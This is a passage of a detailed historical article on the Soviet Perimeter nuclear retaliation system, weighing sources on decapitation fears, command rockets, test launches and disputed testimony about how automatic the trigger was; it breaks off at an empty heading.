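# Perimeter: the Soviet semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation, and why it was built

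## The problem of retaliating after the leadership is dead

Perimeter is a Soviet command system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Soviet engineers developed it in the 1970s, and the armed forces put it into service in the mid-1980s. It combines sensors that detect nuclear explosions, checks on whether the leadership's communication lines still work, a duty crew in a bunker, and command rockets. These rockets carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast the launch order as they fly. Many writers call the whole system the Dead Hand, but the name better fits a fully automatic design that Soviet planners also discussed, which had no crew in the last step.

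To deter a nuclear attack, a state has to convince the other side that it would strike back. It therefore needs second-strike weapons, which can still hit the attacker after the first blow, and both superpowers put a great many of them in hardened silos and on submarines. But someone with the authority to order a launch also has to survive, and the order has to reach the weapons. An attacker with no hope of destroying every missile may still hope to kill a few dozen leaders in one capital, or to wreck the cables and aerials that link them to the silos. Strategists call this a decapitation strike. If it succeeds, the surviving missiles are not launched, so an attacker who expects it to succeed has little reason to fear retaliation.

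One way around this is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors have reported an attack but before its warheads land. The leaders are still alive to give the order, but they must rely on radar and satellite readings, and if the readings are wrong, they have started the war themselves. Soviet officers called this a retaliatory-meeting strike because the outgoing missiles would pass the incoming ones. Riding out an attack means waiting until warheads have landed. The leaders then don't have to guess whether the attack is real, but they may be killed while they wait. A middle course, launch from under attack, means waiting for the first explosions to confirm the attack, then firing while the rest of the warheads are still arriving.

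### The warning timetable

In December 1992, General Varfolomei Korobushin described the timing of a retaliatory launch to an American interviewer in Moscow. He had been deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles, and was responsible for their control systems. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, printed a summary of the conversation based on notes. Korobushin said satellites could detect a missile attack at launch, about 30 minutes before impact. The command did not consider the attack confirmed until radar had established the trajectories, about 14 minutes before the first warhead would arrive. An order from Moscow then took 13 seconds to reach every launch site in the country, and the missiles had a ready time of 60 seconds.

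Subtracting 73 seconds from 14 minutes leaves 12 minutes 47 seconds. Korobushin thought this was ample, since even a leadership that took more than ten minutes to decide would be in time. But 12 minutes 47 seconds is at most what the leaders would have, and it must also cover judging whether the radar picture is accurate, finding the General Secretary, connecting him with his generals and explaining to him what is happening. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 reference book on the Russian arsenal, the leaders would have "only a few minutes" to assess a surprise attack and choose a response.

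By Korobushin's own account, the attack was still unconfirmed during the 16 minutes between satellite and radar detection, so those minutes could not be counted as extra time for a decision. The researcher Pavel Podvig likewise argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that satellites gave independent evidence of an attack without adding to the time for a decision. The military formally accepted Oko, its first early-warning satellite system, only in December 1982, so the engineers who designed Perimeter in the 1970s could not count on a 30-minute warning. Ryabikhin, in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), estimates that satellites gave only about one minute more warning than radar. That is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's 16 minutes for a missile fired from American soil, but it may hold for launches much closer to the radars.

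Sources disagree about whether Soviet leaders ever meant to decide inside this window. Korobushin was sure they did, because he saw no other reason for the country to have spent billions of roubles on so fast a control system. *Strategic Command and Control*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, likewise describes the Soviet system as built on launch on warning. Podvig disagrees. In his account, a high-level commission called in to settle a quarrel between missile design bureaus in the late 1960s rejected launch on warning in favour of riding out an attack. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, so the Soviet Union was under no pressure to use its missiles before losing them. It also had no radars stationed far forward, which made a decision on warning alone extremely risky. In the early 1980s, he writes, the military began moving to launch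 from under attack, which still meant waiting for explosions on Soviet soil.

The 2001 chapter names launch on warning as the main Soviet option. Podvig edited that book, so his later view is a revision, and it seems the better supported of the two. Korobushin's figures of 13 and 60 seconds concern what the system could do, and Podvig grants that it could technically have launched on warning. His own claim is about what the leaders would have done, and for that he relies mainly on a few insiders who described the procedure. If he is right, the danger of decapitation was greater than Korobushin's timetable suggests, because the plan needed leaders who were still alive and able to communicate after the first warheads had exploded.

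### Shorter flights

The 14 minutes apply to missiles launched from the United States. Submarines could fire from much closer, and the satellites covered only some of the waters they might fire from. Elsewhere, warning depended on radar alone, and the 2001 chapter suggests that operators would then have applied stricter criteria and tracked the targets for longer. A submarine attack could therefore leave less time for a decision, because the missiles would arrive sooner and confirmation would take longer. Missiles accurate enough to destroy a buried command post could also reach leaders who had already taken shelter.

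Pershing II, a mobile American missile that arrived in West Germany in 1983, combined a short flight with that kind of accuracy. The CIA memorandum *Answer on Pershing II* (1982) attributes Soviet anxiety to the missile's range, flight time and ability to destroy hardened targets such as buried command centres. Sites on the Polish-Soviet border would first detect the missile about 8 to 10 minutes before impact, though the whole flight would last somewhat longer. Subtracting Korobushin's 73 seconds leaves roughly seven to nine minutes, less than the ten he allowed the leadership for its decision. The memorandum describes the warning as essentially useless.

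Moscow is about 2,000 kilometres from the missile's bases in southern Germany, and published figures for the missile's range fall on either side of that distance. The CIA memorandum gives a nominal 1,800 kilometres, as does Mentzer, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. *The Pershing Missile*, a history by the manufacturer's successor, Lockheed Martin, gives 1,500 miles, or about 2,400 kilometres. The memorandum adds that the contractor had originally claimed a potential of 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow, and that Soviet officials knew of the claim. At the nominal range, Moscow was out of reach by only about 200 kilometres, and a Soviet planner had no good reason to stake the government on that margin.

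Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee, took the longer range for granted. Joining the 1992 interview, he argued that the missiles could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. He overstated this, since even the shorter range covered military targets in the western Soviet Union. But his reasoning shows why the deployment mattered so much for command. A weapon that could kill the leaders but leave most Soviet missiles intact was useful for a first strike only if those missiles would then not be launched.

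### Who could give the order

Soviet control over nuclear weapons was highly centralised from the start. The first bombs were stored as components, and for years special units kept warheads apart from their missiles. In the second half of the 1960s, the military began to keep armed missiles in silos, ready to fire. The General Staff, the military's central planning and command body, at first sent its orders over ordinary military communications. Later, an automated network for the rocket forces called Signal carried a fixed set of orders to the missile units. This saved the time needed to write and read a message, but somebody in authority still had to send the order.

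By the mid-1980s the leadership had a faster arrangement, Kazbek, the automated command network of the strategic nuclear forces. Its portable terminal, the "nuclear briefcase" Cheget, entered service in 1985. According to Ryabikhin, Russia's head of state, defence minister and chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase, and permission to use nuclear weapons requires a code from at least two of the three.

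Podvig reconstructs the sequence that would follow an alarm. The early-warning command centre passes the signal to the General Staff's command post, where the duty officer checks it and calls the leaders together on Kavkaz, a secure conference network. If they agree to act, they use their briefcases to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime the system physically cannot carry a launch order, and this command connects the links that allow it to. Because the command does not itself launch missiles, the leaders can send it on a doubtful warning. The General Staff then waits for confirmation, typically the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only then do the leaders decide whether to order a launch, and they can still refuse, for instance if a single missile has landed and looks like an accident.

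The weak point of the centralised procedure was the interval between the preliminary command and the launch order. The missiles would be ready, but a strike on Moscow in those minutes could kill everyone authorised to launch them. The 2001 chapter acknowledges that, under this procedure, the loss of the top leadership and the central command post could make retaliation impossible.

According to FAS, the General Staff held the launch codes and could start an attack with or without political permission. If so, an attacker trying to prevent retaliation would have had to destroy the General Staff's command posts as well as kill the political leaders. Podvig insists that the preliminary command could not be given without the national leadership. The published evidence does not show which account is right, and an attacker would not have known either.

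### Why Moscow expected a first strike

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, Korobushin firmly believed that the United States was able and willing to strike first. The historians Burr and Savranskaya (2009) point out in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that nearly all the Soviet interviewees in the Pentagon study said the same. Korobushin cited the growing number of American Minuteman missiles, their multiple warheads, and NATO's refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first. He also saw evidence in the weaker protection of American silos compared with Soviet ones, since a country that planned to strike first would not need to harden them.

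According to published accounts, Presidential Directive 59, which President Carter signed in 1980, provided for selective nuclear strikes and the early targeting of Soviet leaders and their command systems if the Soviet Union attacked. Korobushin confirmed that the directive had influenced the General Staff. He also counted American airborne command posts among the signs of a coming attack. The Americans operated these aircraft to preserve command if the posts on the ground were destroyed, but to Korobushin they looked like preparation for fighting a nuclear war. In the same answer, he said that his own side had developed a similar but better system for ordering launches in 1977, which he evidently did not consider aggressive.

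Documents from the time support the Soviet generals' later accounts of their fear of a nuclear strike. Those accounts need support because the generals had reason after the Cold War to present their forces as purely defensive, and memory tends to simplify events. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* summarises papers published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The intelligence programme that followed, Operation RYaN, was named after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In November 1983, just after the NATO exercise Able Archer, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov complained in *Pravda* that such exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression.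 Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who served in the rocket forces at the time, recalled that his unit and others went on combat alert during the exercise. None of this is evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, and the summary does not claim that one was.

If the system that Korobushin dated to 1977 was Perimeter or an early form of it, the work was under way before Directive 59, Pershing II and the war scare. Those events can explain the urgency of the 1980s, but the original motive has to be older. Soviet command depended on a few people in Moscow, and American missiles could reach them within half an hour.

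### Faster decisions, delegation or automation

The Soviet Union could try to get the decision made sooner. That effort produced Korobushin's 13 seconds, but engineers could shorten only the transmission. The leaders still had to decide, and they were not well placed to do so quickly. Burr and Savranskaya relate that at a command exercise in 1972, Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. He trembled when his staff asked him to push a button, and wanted his defence minister to assure him that this was "definitely an exercise". After a stroke in January 1976 he was barely active. His prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had opposed launch on warning so strongly that he forbade people to discuss it.

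Predelegation would give subordinates launch authority in advance, for stated circumstances such as the loss of Moscow. An attacker would then have to find and destroy every post that held it. Soviet planners in the 1960s had assumed they would have time to delegate this authority in a crisis. But predelegation also increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war, a risk the Soviet command was unusually reluctant to accept. Podvig reports that the command system's designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

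An automatic system can retaliate without a decision by any survivor. Sensors register the explosions, a circuit confirms that communications with the leadership are cut, and the system sends the launch order. This removes the risk that an officer will lose his nerve or refuse, but it also means that no officer can notice if the sensors are wrong. Korobushin claimed in 1992 that the Soviet Union had built such a system and would switch it on in a crisis, while other Soviet officials maintained that it had not.

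## Rockets, flight tests and official statements

The evidence for Perimeter's command rocket is much firmer than the evidence for what would set it off. On 30 August 1974, Soviet government decree N695-227 assigned development of the rocket to Yuzhnoye, a missile design bureau in Dnepropetrovsk. The work therefore began well before Directive 59 and the Pershing II, and Korobushin's date of 1977 may refer to an early stage of it.

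Most of the technical detail comes from the reference site missilery.info, whose entry on the rocket draws on Russian histories of the design bureaus, including Yuzhnoye's own. Engineers who write their bureau's history tend to know the dates and designations but have little reason to dwell on failures.

According to the site, Soviet planners originally wanted another channel for the launch order because, by the early 1970s, they thought an enemy might be able to jam the radio links between the high command and the silos. This purpose was narrower than replacing a dead leadership. A General Staff that was alive but had lost its communications could also use a command rocket, and the rocket did not require a machine to decide when to fire it.

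### Building the rocket

Yuzhnoye adapted its existing MR-UR-100 missile, which NATO called the SS-17. RussianSpaceWeb's *MR-UR-100 missile* reports 40 test launches by 1975, seven of which failed. The engineers later switched to an improved version, and the resulting command rocket had the index 15A11. They had a preliminary design by December 1975.

The 15A11 carried a head section, the 15B99, that held a radio transmitter instead of warheads. The transmitter came from the design bureau of the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute. It worked properly only if the head section kept a constant orientation, so Yuzhnoye fitted the section with jets of cold compressed gas that stopped it tumbling and then kept it steady. The designers had experience with such jets from an earlier project, which saved them time and money.

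The rocket also had to survive the attack it was meant to answer. It stood in a hardened, automated silo. According to *System "Perimeter"*, an anonymous and undated article, the rocket's aiming equipment calculated the launch direction when the rocket went on alert and could retain it through a nuclear strike on the silo. Engineers exposed the equipment to the effects of nuclear explosions at laboratories in Kharkov and Arzamas and at the Novaya Zemlya test site. According to missilery.info, it kept working at exposures above the specified levels.

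Flight tests took place at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, the range better known as Baikonur. The range had two experimental silos and a special command post from which operators could launch the rocket remotely on orders from the top of the rocket forces. Korobushin, the general who told American interviewers about an automatic system in 1992, headed the state commission that supervised the flights.

The first 15A11 flew on 26 December 1979 with a dummy transmitter. It climbed to about 4,000 kilometres and came down 4,500 kilometres away. Such a steep path suits a transmitter well. From 4,000 kilometres up, a radio signal has a clear line to receivers as far as 5,800 kilometres away, more than the distance from Moscow to Lake Baikal. A rocket on that path also stays above the atmosphere for roughly three quarters of an hour, so it can repeat the order many times.

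The commission had set aside ten rockets and stopped after seven flights, six of them successful and one partly successful. That is a good result but a small sample. A rocket with a two-in-three chance of success on each flight would have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least six times in seven.

During the trials, the 15B99 also launched real missiles. Technicians fitted extra antennas and receivers to the launchers of three types of intercontinental missile, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. The missiles then took off from operational sites on orders that the 15B99's head section broadcast in flight. The rocket forces later modified all their launchers and command posts in the same way. During the flight tests, the government added a requirement that the 15B99 also send orders to missile submarines and long-range bombers.

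### The exercise of 13 November 1984

The best-known test became public nine years after it happened, when the newspaper article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described it step by step. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer then at the Brookings Institution in Washington, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed key details for him.

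The General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad. It sent a special radio station in the Moscow military district a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The General Staff normally withheld these codes so that nobody at a lower level could launch without permission. Having part of them allowed the station to act on its own if the General Staff stopped communicating. Like the preliminary command in Podvig's reconstruction, the message made a launch possible but did not cause one.

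The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. The rocket flew to within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One SS-18 then left its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula in the far east. American intelligence tracked both missiles, which took off 40 minutes apart, but saw nothing remarkable in them at the time.

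When Blair published this, the Pentagon declined to comment. *Nuclear threat from beyond the grave* (Cornwell, 1993) reported that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. Their doubts were reasonable, since the account rested on interviews that nobody else could check.

Sources disagree about which rocket flew from Kapustin Yar. Blair identifies it as an SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile, with a communications payload. *System "Perimeter"* names the 15A11 instead, but that article is unreliable. It gives an implausible peak of 4,000 metres for the 1979 flight, and it credits Blair's article with first printing the name Perimeter, although the word does not appear in Blair's article. In addition, the 15A11 was a silo-based missile, and its known test silos were at Tyuratam, more than 1,000 kilometres from Kapustin Yar.

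The CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Activity 1 October--31 December 1984 Summary Report 26* (1985) is evidence for the SS-20. It covers a missile that American analysts had labelled KY-14 and judged to be a standard SS-20 booster with a "communications-related" payload instead of a weapon. The Soviets launched it three times from Kapustin Yar in that quarter and six times in all of 1984. Before one of the launches, photographs showed two camouflaged mobile launchers and nine support vans at the site.

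The analysts wrote this more than eight years before Blair's article, so his story cannot have influenced them. But censors blacked out the launch dates, so the published text does not show whether any of the three flights took place on 13 November. The analysts also did not link the payload to launch orders. Their report does establish that a rocket of the kind Blair described was flying from the right place in the right months.

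The 40-minute gap between the launches of the command rocket and the SS-18 is unexplained. Blair puts the flight of a command rocket in wartime at 30 minutes. If the test rocket flew for that long, it was already down when the SS-18 took off, and the silo must have stored the order or waited for some other reason. If the test rocket flew a path as steep as the 15A11's in 1979, it would still have been in the air. Blair does not give the flight time in the test, so either is possible.

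Whatever the explanation, 40 minutes is far longer than the 13 seconds in which Korobushin said an ordinary order reached every launch site. It is also longer than a missile takes to arrive from the United States. The exercise may have run slower than a real launch would, but if the wartime interval was similar, command rockets were of little use for launching missiles before an attack landed and were meant for launching those that survived it.

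Smith, in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, calls the November launches the first operational test of the system. They may have been the first to run the whole chain from the General Staff to a combat missile, but a command rocket had probably launched another missile earlier if the 15A11's trials ended in 1982, which is one of the published dates.

### What a launch can prove

These flights are strong evidence that the communication link worked. A rocket could carry a launch order over a great distance, and a missile in a silo would respond to it. In Blair's account, the local crew did not have to do anything, so an officer in a silo who doubted the order could not have refused it. Even mobile missiles on trucks would fire by themselves. Soviet engineers had therefore automated the last part of the chain, between the command rocket and the weapons, whether a person or a machine started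 it. The November 1984 test required only one missile to respond, so the flights do not show how many would have responded in a war, with damaged receivers and heavy radio interference.

The launches reveal almost nothing about the decision to launch the command rocket. No nuclear weapon exploded near Moscow that day, and the General Staff was alive and had started the exercise itself. Yet nuclear explosions and a broken link to the General Staff were the two signs of attack the system was supposed to detect. Somebody must have simulated them or skipped that step, and Blair does not say which. Observers abroad could not have told whether an officer or a circuit started the first launch, because radars and satellites would pick up the same two launches 40 minutes apart either way.

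### Into service and out again

Sources usually date Perimeter's entry into service to January 1985, two months after the exercise. Both missilery.info and *System "Perimeter"* give this date, though the latter also mentions the system's introduction in 1983. The end of the flight tests is less certain. The main text of missilery.info puts it in March 1982, while a summary on the same page puts it in 1986. Both may be right, since the earlier date refers to the rocket and the later one to the whole complex, including the silo and equipment. Testing could well have continued after 1985, because the complex by then also had to reach submarines and bombers. These differences are small and don't change the order of events: a decree in 1974, a first flight in 1979 and regular duty by the mid-1980s.

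The 15A11 went off duty in June 1995 under START I, the American-Soviet treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons. Yuzhnoye had derived it from a missile that, according to RussianSpaceWeb, Russia retired in 1994. Other command rockets seem to have been in service by June 1995, so the retirement of the 15A11 did not necessarily end Perimeter.

*System "Perimeter"* cites what it calls unconfirmed reports of an SS-20 version called Horn, and assigns it to a regiment at Polotsk in Belarus. It also reports that a version using the Topol, a mobile intercontinental missile known to NATO as the SS-25, went on duty in December 1990. That date fits the INF Treaty of 1987, which obliged the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20s, so a mobile command rocket would have needed a new booster at about that time. Blair, writing in 1993, also placed the command rockets on SS-25 launchers, as well as in SS-17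 silos. Relying only on his interviews, he claimed that Russia was spending heavily to modernise the system and kept it on combat alert at all times.

missilery.info names two later replacements, Barrier and Granit, without dates or details. They may be real programmes, but two names are not much to go on.

### Official statements since 2011

In December 2011 Lieutenant General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on alert. *System "Perimeter"* paraphrases him as saying that the system could pass the necessary signals to the launchers if Russia needed to retaliate. He added that the probability of a nuclear attack was negligible. Because Karakaev commanded the force that operates the missiles, his brief statement is about as authoritative as a public one can be. He confirmed the part of the system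 that the tests had already shown to work, but his reported remarks don't cover who or what would decide to use it.

Many claims about the present system have much less evidence behind them. *System "Perimeter"* describes software "created on the basis of artificial intelligence" that monitors military radio traffic and radiation levels and makes the final decision to retaliate. But the article also states that open sources contain no reliable information about the system and that its description is inferred. Other writers place the command post under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals, but no official has confirmed that either.

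In 2018, just after the United States announced that it would leave the INF Treaty, Viktor Yesin warned that the withdrawal might make Perimeter ineffective as a deterrent. Yesin, the colonel general who recalled going on alert during Able Archer, was a former chief of the rocket forces' main staff, so this was an informed opinion and not an official position. The treaty had abolished the Pershing II, and without it the United States could again station missiles close to Russia. A command rocket can pass an order only to missiles that still exist, and American missiles at that range could destroy more of Russia's missiles before the order went out.

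No later official statement seems to be as direct as Karakaev's. Former president Dmitry Medvedev mentioned the "Dead Hand" in an online post in 2025, but as a threat and without technical detail. As of October 2026, the public case that Perimeter is still in service rests largely on what General Karakaev told one newspaper 15 years ago. Russia has probably kept some version of the system, since it still needs a way to get launch orders to its missiles after an attack. It is not publicly known which rocket the system now uses or how far Russia has modernised the rest of it.

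## What Soviet officials said about how automatic it was

The test launches don't show who or what would have fired the command rockets in a war. No published Soviet document settles this, so the evidence is what people who worked on the system have said since. They broadly agree that the leadership had to arm the system first, but disagree about whether an officer or a circuit would then have launched the rockets.

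### Yarynich's sequence

The fullest description comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who served for about thirty years in the rocket forces and the General Staff and worked on Perimeter. He explained the system to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, whose article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* appeared in *Wired* in 2009.

In peacetime the system was mostly inactive, and a senior official would arm it in a crisis. It then monitored a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet soil. If the sensors registered an explosion, the system checked its communication links to the General Staff's war room.

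If the links still worked, the system waited between 15 minutes and an hour, according to Thompson. If there were no further signs of attack in that time, it shut down, because someone who could order a reply was presumably still alive. If the links were dead, the system immediately gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command. The crew could then launch the command rockets, which would pass the order to the surviving missiles.

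The leaders can prevent a launch by never arming the system. Once they have armed it, the decision does not pass to the crew as long as the General Staff survives and its line works, and nobody has to send a cancellation. If the line fails, the crew can still decline to launch. After the command rockets have taken off, it is too late to stop the retaliation, if Blair is right that the silo crews play no part.

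The two middle steps, detecting the explosion and checking the links, are automatic. A dead link looks the same whether the General Staff has been destroyed or has only lost its cables. If only the cables were lost, the crew would receive launch authority while the country's leaders were alive and perhaps trying to end the war. The waiting period would not prevent this, because it applies only when the links work. The crew would be the only remaining safeguard.

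The arming step Yarynich describes resembles both the preliminary command Podvig describes and the message that opened the November 1984 exercise. All three may be the same command, but no source explicitly connects them.

### Korobushin and Kataev: automatic once armed

Four of the men interviewed for the Pentagon study by Hines and colleagues discussed an automatic trigger. None of them mentions in those passages the kind of bunker crew Yarynich described. The interviews took place in different circumstances, which affects how reliable each one is.

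| Witness | Post | Date | Form of the record | Also present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, responsible for control systems | 10 December 1992 | Summary from notes | Kataev |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff adviser on doctrine and strategy | 14 December 1992 | Transcript of a tape | Nobody listed |
| Vitalii Kataev | Central Committee adviser on defence industry | 23 June 1993 | Record from notes | Viktor Popov, a former colleague |
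| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of TsNIIMash, the leading missile research institute | 11 September 1993 | Summary from notes | Nobody listed |

Korobushin mentioned the system, which he called the Dead Hand, when asked about Presidential Directive 59, the American targeting plan. He said the plan would have been futile because the Dead Hand would launch every remaining Soviet missile even if all the leaders and every nuclear command centre had been destroyed. A combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it, he said, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button".

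When the interviewer asked about accidents, such as an earthquake, Korobushin answered that the system was not on and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis. He did not mention a crew between the sensors and the rockets, though this would have been the natural moment to do so if there had been one. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews, recalls that Korobushin made his disclosure "somewhat spontaneously and with anger".

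Kataev, who had been in the room, gave his own account six months later. He said there were two ways to launch the command rockets. In the first, the central command ordered the launch itself, because the enemy's warheads would arrive too soon for the normal procedure. In the second, the Dead Hand, a decision maker at the centre would "unblock" a mechanism that otherwise prevented launch. Control would then pass to automatic triggers, one for each command rocket, which received sensor readings of light, seismic shock, radiation and atmospheric density. Once launched, each rocket would pass the order to its own group of missiles.

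Kataev described a different system from Yarynich's, with no central bunker. He did not mention any check on the links to the General Staff. He said the decision makers were expected to be dead by the time the rockets fired, but he described nothing that would verify this. If the leaders had unblocked the system in a crisis and a few warheads then landed near one missile field, the trigger there could have launched the local missiles while the leaders were still discussing what to do. In Yarynich's version, the decision would have stayed with the leaders as long as the links to the General Staff worked.

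Some of what Kataev told Hines conflicts with the record of the tests. He dated the first design work to the mid-1960s and said that the command rockets were operational by the mid-to-late 1970s. Unless he meant some rocket earlier than the 15A11, he was off by several years. The printed interview itself gives a later date, "definitely operational by the early 1980s". This comes straight after his description of the Dead Hand, so it is easy to misread as a date for the trigger, but he was answering a question about the missiles.

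Kataev also had a limited view of what the armed forces did with their equipment. In a separate statement for the study, he said his department handled the development and production of weapons and their transfer to the forces, after which their use was entirely up to the military. He was therefore better placed to know that engineers had designed an automatic trigger than to know whether officers ever connected it.

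### Surikov: designed and rejected

Surikov claimed to have designed the trigger. According to the notes of his interview with Hines and colleagues, he and his subordinates worked out the whole arrangement, including seismic, light and radiation sensors that would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. He briefed Yuri Mozzhorin, the director of his institute, and Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry, and both approved. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected the design on the advice of a general he trusted, and the trigger "was never realized".

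According to Surikov, General Korobushin recommended against building the Dead Hand. Korobushin was also the man who told an American that it was in place.

Surikov is in some ways the best of the four witnesses. He spoke about his own work and named the people who made the decision. He also said that he had lost the argument, when an engineer trying to impress a visitor would more likely have said that the army had adopted his system. But he may have resented Korobushin, and he could speak with authority only about the design he had submitted himself. Another institute might have built something similar without his knowledge.

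He gave no date for the rejection. The interviewer inferred that it came after 6 September 1984, when Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff. Baklanov's title suggests a date in 1988, because he became a Central Committee secretary that February and Akhromeyev left his post at the end of the year. If both titles are right for the time of the briefing, Akhromeyev rejected the automatic trigger about three years after Perimeter had entered service. But people often use a man's later title when recalling earlier events, and Baklanov could equally well have approved the design in his earlier job as the minister in charge of the missile industry.

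### Danilevich: too dangerous

Danilevich said that the Soviet Union considered an automatic system and dropped it, as later writers usually report, but the transcript by Hines and colleagues is much less clear-cut than that summary.

The interviewer told Danilevich that other people had described an automatic system of last resort, set off by overpressure or radiation. Danilevich replied that the Americans had had one, and that Soviet engineers had built the same type of system with missiles. After a hit, he said, once seismic activity showed that it was massive, a missile took off and signalled the remaining weapons to launch. Up to this point he could have been describing Korobushin's Dead Hand. The interviewer objected that in the American system, which used a Minuteman missile to carry a radio transmitter, somebody had to push a button. "Yes, that's right," said Danilevich, and added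 that the signal was then transmitted automatically. He may have meant that the Soviet system needed a button as well, or he may only have been agreeing about the American one.

When the interviewer came back to the subject, Danilevich was much more negative. He said both countries had had such ideas, but automation was dangerous because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. It was also less necessary than before, because early warning had improved and missiles could launch within seconds, which left time to gather a group of decision makers. The idea, he said, "was rejected and it was not developed in practice". But a few minutes later, when he listed the places from which a launch order could come, he included "the system of automatic missiles", as though it existed.

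Separating the launch of the command rockets from what they do afterwards may explain most of what Danilevich said. The rockets relay the order automatically, which would explain both the "automatic missiles" and the remark about the signal. The General Staff would then have rejected a sensor circuit that launched the rockets without anyone's consent. The seismic readings don't fit this explanation very well, unless they were there to inform an officer, and Danilevich does not mention one.

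Danilevich's is the only tape among the four interviews. Where he seems to be saying whether the automatic idea was carried out, the transcriber could not make out the words and printed a guess, "not being realized?" The gap does little harm, because his sentence about rejection shortly afterwards is clear. Hines tidied the passage in his summary, which says the Soviets considered such triggers "too dangerous and unreliable and halted their development". In the transcript, Danilevich says nothing about unreliability, and halting development is different from never having developed something. Burr and Savranskaya quote Hines's summary, so readers who start there will think Danilevich was more definite than he was.

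### How much weight the interviews can bear

Hines had worked in American intelligence analysis and began interviewing former Soviet officials in Moscow in 1990. He used interviews because documents from after 1963 were practically inaccessible and his requests to the Defence Ministry and the Central Committee archives failed. He knew that memory distorts events over time, that people tend to defend themselves and their institutions, and that a man may have known less than his rank suggests. To limit these problems, he asked people from different organisations the same questions, interviewed them alone when he could, and avoided passing on what others had told him.

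Hines and colleagues explain that they wanted transcripts of taped interviews, but many of the Soviet officials were uncomfortable with tape recorders. They also accepted records based on notes, and in some cases settled for summaries that the interviewer wrote from memory soon afterwards. They had to rephrase some questions or press for answers with provocative remarks.

Three of the four accounts of the Dead Hand exist only as English notes of conversations in Russian, so their wording cannot support fine distinctions. The summary of Korobushin's conversation says that the system is in place "right now" and, in the next sentence, that certain signs "would have" triggered it, but the change of tense may be the note-taker's. The summary also says that the command rockets go "into orbit", though the 15A11 flew a steep arc and came down again. Either Korobushin, who had headed the rocket's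 test commission, spoke loosely, or the notes are imprecise.

Some of the witnesses were also connected to each other. Korobushin spoke in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part, so Kataev's later account is not independent confirmation, even though it adds details that Korobushin did not give. Kataev and Surikov both belonged to INOBIS, a Moscow defence institute whose staff carried out some of the interviews. Hines thanks both men for helping with the interviews, explaining how Soviet decisions were made and arranging meetings with other officials. The thesis and the Pentagon study print the same testimony, so they count as one source.

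Burr and Savranskaya write that "several" of the interviewees said the automatic trigger was deployed. In the interviews they cite, only Korobushin and Kataev say so outright. Danilevich's early remarks also support the claim, but his later ones count against it.

Hines raised the question of who was best informed with Yuri Kirshin, a former head of the strategy department in the General Staff's military science directorate. Kirshin thought Danilevich would know more than Korobushin about nuclear doctrine, because a small group in the General Staff worked out the most sensitive scenarios and did not share them with the rocket forces. He said Korobushin was technically very knowledgeable but would not necessarily know the context of the orders he was carrying out.

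Another disagreement between the two generals, over limited nuclear strikes, supports this. Korobushin insisted that the Soviet Union had never considered such strikes, even in theory, and said he would know because he had taken part in all the nuclear exercises. Danilevich described General Staff exercises in the 1980s in which commanders answered a handful of American warheads with a similar number of their own. Kataev sided with Korobushin here too, in the sense that the political leadership had never accepted the option. Each man seems to have described the part of a compartmentalised system that he had seen, with more confidence than his partial view justified.

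But Kirshin was talking about doctrine, and whether a trigger existed is at least partly a question about equipment. As the general in charge of the rocket forces' control systems, Korobushin ought to have known more about that equipment than a strategist would. Korobushin's statement is therefore hard to dismiss, though he may have exaggerated when talking to an American about American plans to kill Soviet leaders.

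Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, was much more pessimistic about Soviet command. He had once calculated that the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after a full-scale attack, while the rocket forces' own institute estimated 10 per cent. In 1993 he told Hines that later improvements to the central system had not reduced this loss significantly. It would be strange for him to say this if a trigger that would launch every surviving missile had been in service for years. But his statement is only weak evidence against Korobushin, since Kalashnikov may not have been told about the trigger, or may have left it out because he was asked about the central system.

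### Accounts with a crew

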